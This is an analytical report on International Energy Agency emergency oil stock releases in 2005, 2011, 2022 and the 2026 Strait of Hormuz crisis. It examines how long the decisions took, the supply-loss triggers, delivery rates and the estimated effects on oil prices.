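Hurricane Rita hit the same coast later that month. The IEA (2005) reports that at its next review, the board found that buyers had still not taken all of the 60 million barrels, and it left the remainder on offer in case the combined damage caused new shortages. The action formally ended in December, after consultation with all 26 members. Mandil credited the release, along with lower demand than expected, refineries elsewhere and extra oil from producers, according to Business Recorder's *IEA ends post-Katrina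 oil market bailout*.

### Libya, 2011

An uprising began in Libya in February 2011 and turned into a civil war. By May it had cut the country's oil production from more than 1.5 million barrels a day to 169,000. The market had lost 132 million barrels by the end of that month, according to the IEA (2011). At its peak the loss was about as large as the one after Katrina, but the members did not agree on a release until 23 June, about 120 days after Libyan exports began to fail.

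At first they left the problem to Saudi Arabia. In late February the Saudi government promised to make up for the missing oil, and the IEA said it was prepared to release stocks, according to The National's *Heat is on and the mood has changed*. But Libyan crude is light and low in sulphur, and many refineries in southern Europe could not process heavier Saudi crude. Saudi Arabia offered a special blend, but it attracted little interest, partly because it was expensive for its quality. "We don't just want to store it," an Arab official complained in Reuters' *Saudi, US debated oil reserve swap before OPEC*.

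American officials began pressing other members for a release as early as March. They met "nothing but resistance", a former US energy official told Clayton (2012), whose *Lessons Learned From the 2011 Strategic Petroleum Reserve Release* is the most detailed study of the episode. The later steps were as follows, mostly according to Sheppard and Schneyer (2011), in *Traders abuzz at timing of U.S.-led oil talks, price swings*:

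- **Late April:** Talks begin among the members and within the Secretariat.
- **6 May:** President Barack Obama calls the Saudi king and the emir of Kuwait. American and Saudi officials then discuss a swap, in which light crude from the US reserve would go to Europe and heavier Saudi crude would replace it. The idea fails, partly because the Saudis will not sell their crude at a discount.
- **19 May:** The Governing Board urges producers to act and says it is prepared to consider "using all tools".
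- **8 June:** OPEC fails to agree on higher production. Saudi Arabia wants an increase, but Iran, Venezuela, Algeria and others oppose it. The Saudis then announce an increase of their own.
- **17 June:** Obama authorises a request for an IEA feasibility study. Britain, South Korea and Japan ask for one too.
- **20 June:** The United States asks the IEA to prepare a plan.
- **21 June:** The IEA has a plan and sends it to all 28 members, which have 48 hours to respond.
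- **23 June:** Executive Director Nobuo Tanaka announces a release of 60 million barrels.

Glick writes that serious talks about a collective action began only after the OPEC meeting. That may be true of detailed planning, but Washington had clearly been trying to arrange a release for much longer. Either way, the formal procedure took three of the roughly 120 days.

The board had respectable reasons to wait. Oil demand is low in spring, when many refineries close for maintenance. Saudi cooperation also mattered, because the Saudis could cancel out a release by pumping less. Michael Levi of the Council on Foreign Relations said it took time to get the members to agree while also giving Saudi Arabia a chance to act (Zawya, 2011). Even in June, one analyst quoted by Clayton said most of the refiners he had talked to seemed to have enough oil.

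But crude stocks in Europe had been well below normal for the season since March, and Brent had passed $125 a barrel by the end of April. Clayton thinks that an announcement in March or April might have slowed that rise, and that the long negotiation made prices more volatile. On 5 May oil fell by almost 10 per cent within hours, and many traders later wondered whether someone had leaked news of the talks. In the week before the announcement, hedge funds cut their bets on higher prices by as much as 40 per cent. Sheppard and Schneyer found no evidence that officials had knowingly leaked anything, but talks that last two months are more likely to leak than talks that last a day.

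### The charge that the release was about price

The delay also made the IEA's explanation harder to believe. Critics asked why the members had waited until June if the loss of Libyan oil was an emergency. Some analysts called Libya "good cover" for an attempt to lower fuel prices. American Republicans accused Obama of using the reserve to win votes, and Iran's representative at OPEC said the IEA was "interfering", according to the Los Angeles Times.

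According to UPI (2011), the IEA replied that if it had wanted to control prices, it would have been tempted to act in February, when the conflict began. It said its purpose was to add oil until producers could deliver more. Glick also defends the agency, arguing that prices had already fallen from their spring peak when the members decided, and that Obama could have sold American oil without the IEA if he had wanted only cheaper petrol.

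These defences are weaker than they seem. The United States had been asking for a release since March, so the lack of action in the spring may show only that other governments refused. Obama also had a reason not to act alone, since Levi pointed out that an American release would probably have had less effect than a joint one.

The IEA had also made its concern about prices plain. In May the board said there were growing signs that higher oil prices were affecting the economic recovery, according to Fox Business' *West's oil agency urges OPEC*, and on 23 June Tanaka told reporters that high prices were damaging every country's economy. The loss of Libyan oil was real and allowed the members to act within their own rules, but they would hardly have done so if oil had been cheap.

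### What buyers took, and why no second release followed

All 28 members agreed to the plan, but only 12 released oil. These were the countries that had emergency stocks and accounted for more than 1 per cent of the group's consumption. By 11 July they had made 59.8 million barrels available, of which 38.1 million came from public stocks and 21.7 million from reducing the stocks that industry was required to hold, according to the IEA (2011).

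Fifteen companies bought the entire American share of 30.64 million barrels, for delivery in August, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Summary of 2011 SPR Sale*. Germany sold only 63 per cent of the 4.2 million barrels it offered, because much of its crude was the heavy kind that refiners could already get from the Gulf.

The figure for public stocks reflects the results of these sales, so buyers took at least 64 per cent of the total. The lower obligations on industry probably added much less oil. European companies already held more refined products than their governments required, as Clayton points out, and could have sold the surplus earlier if that had been profitable. The IEA answered that lower obligations were "no less effective" than a sale, since companies could use the oil when they needed it. This may be true in a severe shortage, but in 2011 most of the companies'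 extra oil was refined fuel, which Europe did not lack.

The IEA had promised to review the release within 30 days. A week before the deadline, a French government source told Reuters that Germany and Italy had been "not much in favour" of the June decision and were likely to resist another release. Analysts thought Germany minded high prices less because its economy was strong, while the French source attributed Italy's position partly to its historic ties with Libya. A European diplomat objected that the reserves were "not a tool for markets".

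On 21 July the Secretariat concluded that the release had largely achieved its aims and did not seek another. The IEA (2011) reported that OPEC production had risen by 840,000 barrels a day in June and that much of the released oil was only just reaching the market. These were reasonable grounds for stopping, but the Secretariat would also have had little prospect of getting agreement to continue.

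Germany and Italy had apparently disliked the first release but did not block it. Real Instituto Elcano's *The International Energy Agency Responds to the Libyan Crisis* reported that agreement had been so hard to reach that some wondered whether the members would ever agree again.

### Ukraine, 2022

In 2022, IEA members agreed on a release five days after Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February. The IEA had said around the start of that week that its members stood ready to act. On 28 February Executive Director Fatih Birol announced a special meeting for the next day, and the United States was exploring a joint release, according to S&P Global's *IEA to hold special meeting March 1 on market stability* (2022). On 1 March ministers unanimously agreed to offer 60 million barrels, half of them from the United States. Pledges eventually reached 62.7 million barrels.

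The board was responding to a supply loss that it expected but had barely begun. Russia exported about 5 mb/d of crude, commercial stocks were at their lowest since 2014, and other producers had little spare capacity. According to the IEA, the members wanted to send a "unified and strong message" that there would be no shortfall. The Lithuanian Ministry of Energy's *IEA Member Countries to release oil reserves* (2022) described the aim as stabilising prices, which the IEA does not officially accept as a reason for a release. This time, the question of price as a motive caused no visible dispute.

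The second release was less orderly. On 31 March, the day before IEA members were due to discuss a joint release, President Joe Biden announced that the United States would sell 180 million barrels over six months, or about 1 mb/d. Two anonymous sources, one from a member country, said that Washington had not told the agency or its members in advance, according to Reuters' *Biden sidelined global energy partners with record emergency oil release* (2022).

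On 1 April ministers agreed to a second collective action but announced no volume, and the IEA (2022) said details would follow early the next week. The agency's leaders then sought contributions from one government after another. By 7 April they had 60 million barrels from members other than the United States, and the IEA added 60 million of Biden's 180 million, for a total of 120 million.

The IEA said it had set the American share by its usual method, based on oil consumption, according to Reuters' *IEA details plan to release 120mn barrels of oil to cool prices*. The United States accounts for about half of the group's consumption, so a share of 60 million out of 120 million barrels looks right. But the United States also planned to sell another 120 million barrels, which brought its share of the combined total to three quarters.

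To match the full American release, the other members would have had to offer about 180 million barrels. One of the sources told Reuters that this was impossible because "no one had such stocks", but that is doubtful, since members other than the United States promised about 254 million barrels in 2026, mostly from stocks. In 2022 they may have been unwilling to release so much, or unable to do so at short notice.

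### Did the board decide, or endorse what Washington had chosen?

In April 2022 the board mostly endorsed an American decision. The US Department of Energy confirmed that its release was "independent" of the IEA, though it said it had been in frequent contact with the agency. In the *Statement by Press Secretary Jen Psaki on Unprecedented IEA Release* (2022), the White House presented the other members' contribution as a response to Biden's announcement. The board could not have reduced or delayed the American release of 180 million barrels. The other governments could still decide whether to join and how much to contribute.

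Even so, they might well have released some oil without Biden's announcement, because the meeting on 1 April was already planned. The IEA told Reuters that it had consulted every member and followed its procedures for both decisions. This can be true even if his announcement surprised everyone, because no IEA procedure requires a member to ask before selling its own oil.

The United States can't always get the IEA to release oil when it wants. In 2011 the other members held out for about three months. In November 2021 President Biden announced a release of 50 million barrels to bring down prices as demand recovered from the pandemic. Britain, Japan and South Korea joined, but the IEA didn't take part because it saw no major loss of supply.

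The United States has more power to limit a release than to force one. The other members can refuse an American proposal, but without American oil they could make only a much smaller release. The United States supplied about half of the oil in the collective actions of 2011 and 2022, and North America offered a similar share in 2005.

### Where the time went

The formal steps caused very little of the delay. The consultation took at most a day in 2005 and two days in 2011, and in March 2022 ministers decided the day after Birol announced their meeting. The second decision of 2022 was the slowest, when the IEA needed six more days to settle the volume.

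Uncertainty explains part of the delay in 2011. In March nobody knew how long Libya's exports would be missing, how much Saudi Arabia would add or whether European refiners could use the Saudi oil. Some of this became clearer after OPEC met in June. But the board knew even less when it acted on 1 March 2022, because it could only guess how much Russian oil the market would lose. Governments that wanted to show support for Ukraine treated uncertainty as a reason to release oil early rather than a reason to wait, as it had been in 2011.

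Disagreement over whether to act at all seems to have mattered most, but its effect depended partly on the procedure, because a rule that lets any government object lets reluctant ones delay. A majority vote might have been faster in 2011 if only Germany and Italy had doubts, since they could not have blocked it, but the resistance that American officials met in March may have been much wider. Even a majority could not have made the German government sell its oil if it had refused.

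The United States could have started selling its own oil in March 2011 without anyone's permission. Instead, it spent three months looking for partners and waiting for Saudi Arabia, so at least some of the delay was its own choice.

The table counts the days from Katrina's landfall, the first cuts in Libyan exports and the invasion of Ukraine. The IEA's published totals for 2022 show how much oil members offered, not how much buyers took.

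| Release | Disruption began | Members agreed | Days between | Million barrels offered | Share taken up | Known disagreement |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|---|---|
| Katrina | 29 August 2005 | 2 September 2005 | 4 | 60 | Some still unsold at the board's second review | None reported |
| Libya | Late February 2011 | 23 June 2011 | About 120 | 60 | At least 64 per cent | Early resistance to US lobbying; Germany and Italy reluctant |
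| Ukraine, first release | 24 February 2022 | 1 March 2022 | 5 | 62.7 | No figure | None reported |
| Ukraine, second release | 24 February 2022 | 1 April 2022, volume on 7 April | 36, or 42 to the volume | 120 | No figure | Complaints that the US had not consulted other members |

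## What did the 2026 Strait of Hormuz crisis show?

In March 2026 IEA members responded to the largest supply loss in the history of the oil market with their largest stock release. They agreed on it eleven days after the war that caused the loss began, and the formal consultation took about a day. The loss was probably about twice the treaty's general trigger, but there is no public sign that the Secretariat made a finding. Delivery was much slower. Early plans were to release 400 million barrels within about three months, but after almost seven months members had released 325 million.

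### From the first strikes to the decision

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began striking Iran. According to Al-Monitor (2026), Iran attacked targets across the Gulf and effectively shut the Strait of Hormuz, the channel between Iran and Oman. About 20 million barrels a day of crude oil and refined products had passed through the strait in 2025, a quarter of the world's seaborne oil trade. By 11 March exports through the strait had fallen below 10 per cent of their pre-war level, and the IEA said producers in the region were having to cut output.

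At first the IEA saw no need for a release. On 6 March, when traffic through the strait had almost stopped, Birol said that there was "plenty of oil in the market" and that the problem was logistical, according to Argus Media's *IEA's Birol says no plans to release oil stocks yet* (2026). He had spent the previous days calling large producers and importers, including Saudi Arabia, Brazil, India and Japan. The market had been in surplus before the war, and the IEA expected a deficit only if the blockage lasted.

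On 9 March Brent rose to nearly $120 a barrel, its highest price since 2022. That day Birol joined a call of finance ministers from the Group of Seven (G7), an informal club of the United States, Canada, Japan, Italy, Britain, Germany and France. He urged them to release reserves quickly, according to Adnkronos' *G-7 Eyes Joint Oil Reserve Release* (2026). Three more days of closure may have changed his assessment of supply, but the higher price also made waiting much harder to defend.

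The ministers decided to wait anyway. An official said that nobody opposed a release and that the ministers only needed more analysis to settle the timing (Strupczewski, 2026, *Broad agreement in G7 not to release oil reserves just yet*, Ada Derana). The same article cites a Financial Times report that three of the seven countries, including the United States, already supported a release. The European Commission said that Europe faced no imminent shortage.

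On 10 March the G7's energy ministers also did not agree on a release and asked the IEA to assess the situation. A G7 source told Reuters that no country was physically short of crude, but prices were rising too sharply for governments to do nothing, according to Cyprus Mail (2026). Birol held an extraordinary meeting of all the IEA's member governments the same day. By the next day the energy ministers supported the use of reserves "in principle", according to AFP's *G7 energy ministers 'ready' to take 'necessary measures' on oil reserves* (2026).

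On 11 March, before the IEA had announced a result, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi said that Japan would "act first" and might start releasing oil on 16 March. Reuters' sources expected the IEA to announce its decision that day, an hour after the deadline for objections, and G7 leaders to meet an hour later, according to Daily Sabah's *IEA to reportedly propose record release of strategic oil stocks* (2026). All 32 IEA members agreed to release 400 million barrels, and the G7 leaders welcomed the decision.

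### Who really decided?

An official at the 9 March call expected the G7's leaders to make the final decision. Formally, the IEA's members had to agree, and any one of them could have held up the plan. But the G7 countries later provided 334 million (78 per cent) of the 426 million barrels in the IEA's list of national contributions. The other 25 members could have offered only a small release on their own, so the G7's hesitation on 9 and 10 March was enough to delay the plan.

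Within the G7, the United States seems to have pushed hardest for a release. An EU diplomat said that pressure came "mainly from the US government" (Hernandez and Lawler, 2026, *IEA members agree to record strategic oil reserve release to tame prices*). Interior Secretary Doug Burgum welcomed the plan, but said he did not believe the world was short of energy and called the closure a temporary "transit problem". If the US government saw no shortage, it was presumably worried about the price. The members did not have to decide whether high prices alone could justify a release, because the loss of supply was large enough to justify one under the IEA's rules.

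The decision came eleven days after the first strikes, compared with four days after Katrina, five days after the invasion of Ukraine, and four months in the case of Libya. A quicker consultation could have saved a day at most. The rest of the time was spent waiting to see how long the strait would stay closed and persuading the largest governments to agree.

### Was the loss above 7 per cent?

The IEA's announcements of the release do not compare the loss with the treaty's threshold, but other published figures allow a rough test. It rests on four assumptions:

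1. World supply before the war was about 100 mb/d. The strait carried about 20 mb/d, and Al-Monitor puts its share of the world's oil at about 20 per cent.
2. The net loss was 14 mb/d. This is the estimate that The Maritime Executive (2026) gave on 10 March, after allowing for 6 mb/d that Saudi Arabia had rerouted through the Red Sea.
3. Supplies to IEA members fell by the same percentage as world supply, as the agency's emergency manual assumes when better data are missing.
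4. Members consumed 45 mb/d in the base period, and forecasters had expected them to receive the same amount in the spring of 2026.

On these assumptions, members lost 14 per cent of their supply, or 6.3 mb/d. That is twice the general trigger and above the treaty's higher threshold of 12 per cent. The group's percentage loss would be the same at any level of consumption, because the third assumption applies the same percentage to any total. The other choices affect it more, as the following variations show.

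| Case | Members' loss, mb/d | Share of consumption | Thresholds reached |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| The four assumptions above | 6.3 | 14.0% | 7% and 12% |
| Other producers replace 3 mb/d | 5.0 | 11.0% | 7% |
| Forecast supply was 5% above base-period consumption | 4.4 | 9.7% | 7% |
| Members bear only a fifth of the world's loss | 2.8 | 6.2% | None |
| A planned release of 3.3 mb/d counts as supply | 3.0 | 6.7% | None |

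Extra production or a surplus before the war would probably not have kept the loss below 7 per cent. For that, other producers would have had to add more than 7 mb/d, or forecast supply would have had to exceed past consumption by more than 8 per cent.

The share of the lost oil that would have gone to members matters more. Neither China, the largest importer of crude, nor India is a member. If members bore less than about 22 per cent of the world's loss, the general trigger would not apply. Such a low share is unlikely to have lasted, since members consume almost half of the world's oil and Asian refiners that lost their Gulf cargoes would have bid for oil from elsewhere. But in the first weeks, members may have been due to receive that small a share of the missing cargoes.

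The last row of the table reflects the board's 1995 decision that the Secretariat should take planned stock releases into account. Hernandez and Lawler calculated that releasing 100 million barrels in a month would supply about 3.3 mb/d. If the Secretariat counted all of that as supply to members, the loss would fall just below the trigger. Members averaged only 1.6 mb/d until October, which would have left them 10.4 per cent short in the same disruption. A plan to release stocks could therefore have justified not making a finding in March, even though members later delivered too little to cover the gap.

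For a single country, the selective trigger was probably easier to reach. A member that received a third of its oil through the strait and lost nine tenths of that third would have been short by 30 per cent until it found other suppliers.

### A trigger nobody is known to have used

The IEA's public statements on the release do not mention a finding by the Secretariat, a member's request for one, or the treaty's sharing system, which the IEA did not use. A government could have requested a finding privately, but if so, the IEA announced no result.

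The most likely explanation is the 1995 policy of trying lighter measures first. Another possible explanation is the exception in Lantzke's 1980 letter for losses expected to end soon. On 6 March, Birol described the closure as "a temporary disruption", which fits that exception well.

On 16 March Birol said the world had already lost more oil than in 1973 (Gurky, *IEA says oil markets stabilizing after emergency stock release*, 2026). War was also one of the causes that Lantzke's letter expressly covered. By 13 April the fighting had damaged more than 80 energy facilities, over a third of them severely, and the IEA thought it might take up to two years to restore the region's output (Argus Media, *IEA prepared for follow-up oil release*, 2026).

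Even Japan, which was suffering badly, asked Birol to consider another coordinated stock release, telling him that the effects on Asia were becoming "increasingly severe," according to S&P Global. Japan needed other governments' goodwill, so it would have had little to gain from a formal dispute with them about sharing oil. It could also buy American or other oil on the open market if it was willing to pay.

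### How long the oil took to arrive

The decision let each member release its oil over a period that suited its "national circumstances". The regional plans that the IEA (2026) published on 15 March were as follows:

| Region | Million barrels | Share of crude oil | Available from |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Asia and Oceania | 108.6 | 60% | Immediately |
| Europe | 107.5 | 32% | End of March |
| Americas | 195.8 | 100% | End of March |

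Members had therefore planned to make only about a quarter of the oil available in the first two and a half weeks. If the world was losing 14 mb/d, it would have lost about 430 million barrels by the end of March, roughly as much as the whole release was meant to provide.

The delay before the first deliveries was in line with past releases, but the oil then came more slowly than governments had led people to expect. Reuters' sources said that members would spread the oil over at least two months, and Spain's energy minister, Sara Aagesen, said they would have up to 90 days. Delivering 400 million barrels within 90 days would have required an average of at least 4.4 mb/d and finished around early June. By 3 October, 206 days after the decision, members had released about 325 million barrels, an average of 1.6 mb/d, according to Xinhua's *325 mln barrels of oil released from strategic reserves*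 (2026).

One likely reason is that the members had agreed on a total but not on a common deadline, so no government was late under the terms of the decision. Slow delivery also had an advantage, because members that had sold everything by June would have had nothing left to deliver from this release when diesel ran short in the autumn. Nobody could have been sure in March that disruption to Gulf shipping would last through the summer, as it did. But the members still had about 1.1 billion barrels in public stocks in October, so they could have delivered the first 400 million barrels on time and agreed on a second release.

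### The October promise of 100 million barrels

By autumn, diesel was the most urgent problem. According to *IEA to accelerate oil reserve release* (Abnett and Hansen, 2026), the wars in Iran and Ukraine had damaged refineries and disrupted tanker traffic, and diesel prices had reached record highs in many markets. President Donald Trump warned that he might ban exports of American diesel unless other countries put more of their own on the market.

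On 2 October the G7's leaders promised to release up to 100 million barrels of diesel and other oil over four months. Five days later IEA members agreed to finish the March release as soon as possible and to prioritize diesel. The board confirmed this on 15 October and said the total would exceed the original 400 million barrels.

Members had already promised most of this oil in March. They had released 325 million barrels and now promised about 100 million more, for a total of about 425 million, compared with the 426 million promised in March. Euronews' *G7's 100-million-barrel pledge tied to March oil release* (2026) cited a document showing that the G7's announcement was meant to complete the March release. Some members released more than they had pledged, but how much that added is unclear because the March list included 28 million barrels of extra production and the October statement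 referred to stocks.

The promised speed was modest too. Releasing 100 million barrels over four months means about 0.8 mb/d, half the average rate since March. Deliveries did pick up somewhat after the start of October, when the released total rose from about 325 million to 330 million barrels in twelve days, or roughly 0.4 mb/d. Between 15 October and 13 November, the amount outstanding fell from about 100 million to 71 million barrels, or roughly 1 mb/d. These totals are rounded, so the rates are approximate.

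The Governing Board's plan included more than 20 million barrels of diesel, according to Xinhua. That was about a tenth of the diesel in members' public stocks. The March contributions had been poorly suited to a diesel shortage, since 301 million of the 426 million barrels were crude and only 125 million were refined products of all kinds. The American share was entirely crude. Extra crude helps little when refining capacity is short, as members had found after Katrina. But in March they were losing supplies of both crude and products, and they could not have known how many refineries the war would damage. They are more open to criticism for taking until October to give diesel priority.

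Trump's threat to ban diesel exports also put the other members in an awkward position, because a ban would have withdrawn fuel from the same market that the IEA was trying to supply. No rule of the stock release procedure would have prevented a ban. The threat seems to have helped produce the G7's pledge within days.

### What happened to prices

The Brent prices below, for the main turning points, come from Semafor's *G7 leaders agree not to release oil reserves* (2026), Sweetcrude Reports, EconoTimes' *December Brent Posts Highest Close Since April Amid Oman Tanker Attack* (2026) and AsiaOne's *Oil inches up after more than 2% drop* (2026).

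| Date in 2026 | What had just happened | Brent, dollars a barrel |
|---|---|---:|
| 9 March | Prices surged overnight | Nearly 120 |
| 10 March | Trump called the war "very complete" | Below 90 |
| 11 March | Members agreed on the release | About 92 |
| 16 March | Asian stocks were due to reach the market | Over 102 |
| 30 October | Another attack on a tanker near Oman | 117.64 |
| 4 December | Gulf exports had largely recovered | About 93 |

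On the day of the decision, oil rose by nearly 4 per cent as further attacks hit ships in the strait. The market analyst Gary Ross said traders had already priced in the announcement. He was partly right, because prices fell on 10 March after the Wall Street Journal reported that the IEA had proposed a record release. Measuring price changes only from 11 March therefore misses any effect of that report.

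Birol claimed on 16 March that the release had calmed markets, pointing out that oil was much cheaper than a week earlier. His comparison starts at the peak of 9 March, and much of the fall came before the decision, when Trump suggested that the war might soon end. Brent rose by about $10 between the announcement and Birol's statement. The price might have risen further without the release, but his figures cannot show that.

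### Too late, too small?

The argument that members acted too late is mainly about the first ten days. Traffic through the strait had nearly stopped by 6 March, and offering stocks then might have limited the panic of 9 March. Birol defended the delay at the time by saying that the market was well supplied, which was true of oil already in tanks and on ships. Waiting was reasonable if the strait was likely to reopen soon, but it was too risky once 14 mb/d could be lost and most of the emergency oil needed weeks to reach buyers.

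Analysts also called the release too small. Even at 3.3 mb/d it would have covered less than a quarter of the net loss, and the 1.6 mb/d that members delivered covered about a ninth. Ross said only the end of the conflict could prevent much higher prices and "some demand destruction", meaning that people would use less oil because they could not afford it. Part of the adjustment came from outside the agency. China sharply cut its crude imports and refinery output after the strait closed, according to AsiaOne's *Oil extends rally as mounting attacks on Gulf shipping raise supply concerns* (2026). This left more oil for other buyers.

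Birol replied that members had used only about 20 per cent of their stocks and could release more. This would have been more convincing if they had released the first 400 million barrels faster. He also said that stocks merely reduced "the pain" and that the real solution was to reopen the strait. That is convincing, because even all 1.8 billion barrels of public and obligated industry stocks would have replaced 14 mb/d for only about four months.

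A second release never got beyond consultations that spring. On 23 March Birol said that the IEA was talking to governments in Asia and Europe and that no particular price would trigger a release, according to World Energy's *IEA consulting with governments on further oil stock releases* (2026). On 13 April he said the agency was "ready to act immediately", but that another release would take time because all 32 members had to be consulted. On the same day the United States began what it called a blockade of Iranian oil exports, which threatened to remove more oil from the market.

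Sixteen security experts also criticised the IEA in an open letter. They called stock releases and fuel saving "temporary fixes" and asked the agency to help governments move away from oil and gas. *Security experts urge IEA to step up energy crisis response* (2026), from Oil Change International, a group that campaigns against fossil fuels, notes that on 20 March the IEA had proposed ten ways to save oil, such as lower speed limits and working from home. The IEA's own analysis found that these would not have made up for the lost supply even if governments had adopted all ten. The experts may be right about the long term, but new power plants and electric cars could not have replaced Gulf oil in the spring of 2026.

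In November, Gulf loadings of crude and products were back above 80 per cent of their pre-war level, as tankers crossed the strait at night with their tracking systems off. If pre-war loadings were about 20 mb/d, the remaining loss was less than 4 mb/d, or 4 per cent of world supply, below the general trigger. Oil still cost roughly 30 per cent more than before the war, according to Ship & Bunker's *Investors Break Oil Gains Pattern As Glut Signs Persist* (2026). In early December, several more tankers struck mines in the strait, and Iran threatened to attack oil terminals across the region if anyone attacked its own energy infrastructure.

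## Do releases work, and would an automatic trigger do better?

Releases from the American reserve lowered the price of oil by an estimated 6 per cent in 1991 and 2005 and 11 per cent in 2011, according to *Does Drawing Down the U.S. Strategic Petroleum Reserve Help Stabilize Oil Prices?* (Kilian and Zhou, 2019). That benefit is real but modest compared with the rise of about 50 per cent in the first week of the 2026 war. An automatic trigger would have started some past releases earlier and others later.

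### Why the effect is hard to measure

Governments release oil when something is already pushing the price up. If oil goes from $90 to $100 in the month after a release, the release looks useless, although the price might otherwise have reached $105. A release can just as easily get undeserved credit when a crisis ends. Oil mostly cost between $90 and $110 a barrel until 14 June 2026, when the United States and Iran announced a memorandum of understanding, according to the Chicago Fed's *The Aftermath of the 2026 Oil Shock* (2026). By late June it was back near its pre-war price. IEA members were releasing oil throughout, but the partial reopening of the Strait of Hormuz explains the fall much better.

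If traders expect a release, they also sell beforehand, so the price may hardly move on the day of the announcement.

A barrel released from a public reserve also doesn't always add a barrel to supply, because a refiner can buy it and leave its own oil in the tank. In the long run, companies that count on government releases have less reason to store oil. In a model of food markets in *Food Price Stabilization Policies* (Gouel, 2015), private storage disappeared when the government itself stored the ideal amount.

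### What the studies found

Kilian and Zhou built a statistical model of the world oil market with monthly data from October 1977 to October 2018. It tracks oil production, economic activity, oil stocks, the price of oil and the size of the American reserve. The model separates changes in the reserve that are reactions to the market from changes that the market does not explain. The unexplained changes, which make up 55 per cent of the variation, let them estimate what the price would have been without a release.

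The estimated price cuts in the table are theirs. The volumes, which include test sales and loans, come from Kelly (2023), *The Price Impact of Strategic Petroleum Reserve Releases on Oil Industry Firms*.

| Release | Million barrels delivered | Price cut | Dollars a barrel | Price cut per 10 million barrels |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1990-91 | 21.2 | 6% | Under 2 | 2.8% |
| 2005 | 20.8 | 6% | 3 | 2.9% |
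| 2011 | 30.6 | 11% | 12 | 3.6% |

The 2011 release stands out in dollars mostly because oil was expensive and the United States sold about 50% more of it. The effect per barrel was fairly similar each time, partly because the method assumes that a given release has the same percentage effect in any month. The model therefore can't show whether releasing a barrel early in a panic helps more than releasing it three months later, which is what anyone choosing a trigger would most like to know.

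The estimates are also imprecise. For a single release of 1.8 million barrels, the plausible effect within three months ranges from nothing to 3 per cent. Other IEA members often released stocks at the same time, so some of the effect attributed to the American reserve may have come from their oil.

Other researchers disagree about the size of the effect. According to Kelly's review, Newell and Prest (2017) found that releasing 10 million barrels temporarily lowers the price by 2 to 3 per cent, Considine (2006) found that it takes 30 million barrels to lower it by 3.5 per cent, and Stevens (2014) found no link.

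For the 2022 releases, two US Treasury officials used a simpler method. Harris and Wolfram (2022), in *The Price Impact of the Strategic Petroleum Reserve Release*, divided the percentage change in supply by the elasticity of demand, a measure of how much less people consume when the price rises. They assumed that a 1 per cent price rise cuts consumption by between 0.08 and 0.20 per cent. The United States and its partners were adding 1.33 mb/d, or about 1.33 per cent of world supply:

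- With an elasticity of 0.08, the price falls by 1.33 ÷ 0.08, or about 17 per cent.
- With an elasticity of 0.20, it falls by 1.33 ÷ 0.20, or about 7 per cent.

At $105 a barrel, this comes to between $7 and $17.50. Dividing by the 42 gallons in a barrel gives the published result, a cut of 17 to 42 cents a gallon in the price of petrol. Without the partners' oil, the result was 13 to 31 cents.

The calculation assumes that no producer responds to the lower price and that refiners pass on the whole saving. It also ignores a rise of 17 million barrels in private American crude stocks between late March and mid-July, though even if the release caused all of it, that is only about 0.15 mb/d. An economist quoted in E&E News' *Biden's use of oil reserves overshadows past presidents* called the estimates reasonable but said they relied on "fairly heroic assumptions". Many analysts expected a cut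 of only about 15 cents, according to Visualizing Energy's *Can releases from the Strategic Petroleum Reserve lower energy prices?*

By the Treasury's method, the net loss of 14 mb/d in the 2026 crisis should have raised the price by 70 to 175 per cent. It rose by only about 50 per cent, presumably because companies drew on their own stocks and the market had been in surplus before the war. If losing 14 mb/d raised the price by 50 per cent, then the 1.6 mb/d that members delivered on average would have lowered it by about 6 per cent, or $6 on a $100 barrel. This is only a rough estimate, since much of the early price rise reflected fear of what might come, but it is close to what Kilian and Zhou found for 1991 and 2005.

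Some of that benefit will be lost when the borrowed oil is returned. The United States lent companies 172 million barrels as its share of the 2026 release, and they are due to return about 200 million by 2028, according to *Fueling Inflation Risks* (2026). Kilian and Zhou studied a loan from 2000, when the government lent refiners about 30 million barrels of crude to make more heating oil. The loan temporarily lowered the oil price by as much as 14 per cent, but by the end of the programme the price was about $2 higher than it would otherwise have been.

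### The announcement and the oil

A credible promise to release oil next month can lower the price today, because anyone storing oil in the hope of a higher price has a reason to sell now. Once delivered, the oil also lets people consume more without bidding up the price.

Kelly tried to isolate the first effect with an event study, which compares share prices around an announcement with those predicted from movements in the wider stock market. The sample covers 40 American announcements since 1985 and 36 oil companies. From two days before each announcement to two days after, the companies' shares lost an average of 0.32 per cent relative to that prediction. They lost 0.69 per cent around releases other than pure loans, but gained 0.71 per cent around pure loans.

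These movements are small, and share prices measure oil prices only indirectly. The five-day window also captures other news, which for the 1991 release includes the first air strikes on Iraq. Kelly counts 31 March and 1 April 2022 as separate events, although their windows nearly coincide.

Oil prices have responded differently to individual announcements. American oil fell by 7 per cent on 31 March 2022, when Biden announced the release of 180 million barrels, but was just over $120 by 8 June, according to the investment site ETF Trends. On 7 October 2026, when IEA members agreed to speed up their deliveries, Brent fell by only 38 cents, to $100.20. MarineLink's *Oil Stabilizes as IEA Moves to Speed Up Emergency Stock Releases* (2026) reported that analysts and some governments doubted that the promised 100 million barrels were all new. Traders may therefore have learned little from the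 announcement.

Kilian and Zhou's monthly data can't separate the two effects. When the notice and the oil fall in different months, the model may count the market's response to the notice as a change in private storage demand. They therefore consider their 2011 figure a lower bound. Their 1991 estimate of less than $2 could be one too, since the notice came in January and the first oil left the reserve in February. The notice may therefore have accounted for a little more of that January's price collapse.

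### What a fixed rule would gain

An automatic trigger would save time, especially when governments disagree over whether an emergency exists. According to an article from PE Media Network, leaders ignored calls to use strategic stocks until 2022. That is a fair description of 1979 and the autumn of 1990, but it overlooks three collective actions before 2022.

A rule could also make politically motivated releases harder. In January 2023 the US House of Representatives voted 221 to 205 to restrict releases without a severe supply interruption, after Republicans accused Biden of abusing the reserve, according to S&P Global (2023). Under the bill, the government would have needed a plan to open more federal land to oil and gas production before such a release. That condition has nothing to do with emergencies, which suggests that writing a rule can be as political as releasing oil.

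The third gain is predictability. When IEA members announced the March 2026 release, the research group Employ America welcomed it as a credible signal but noted that the timing and rate were still unclear. In October the G7 did not say whether its 100 million barrels included oil that members already owed, according to Hürriyet Daily News. A refiner deciding whether to buy an expensive cargo needs to know how much additional oil is coming, when and how fast, and it could learn this in advance from a published rule.

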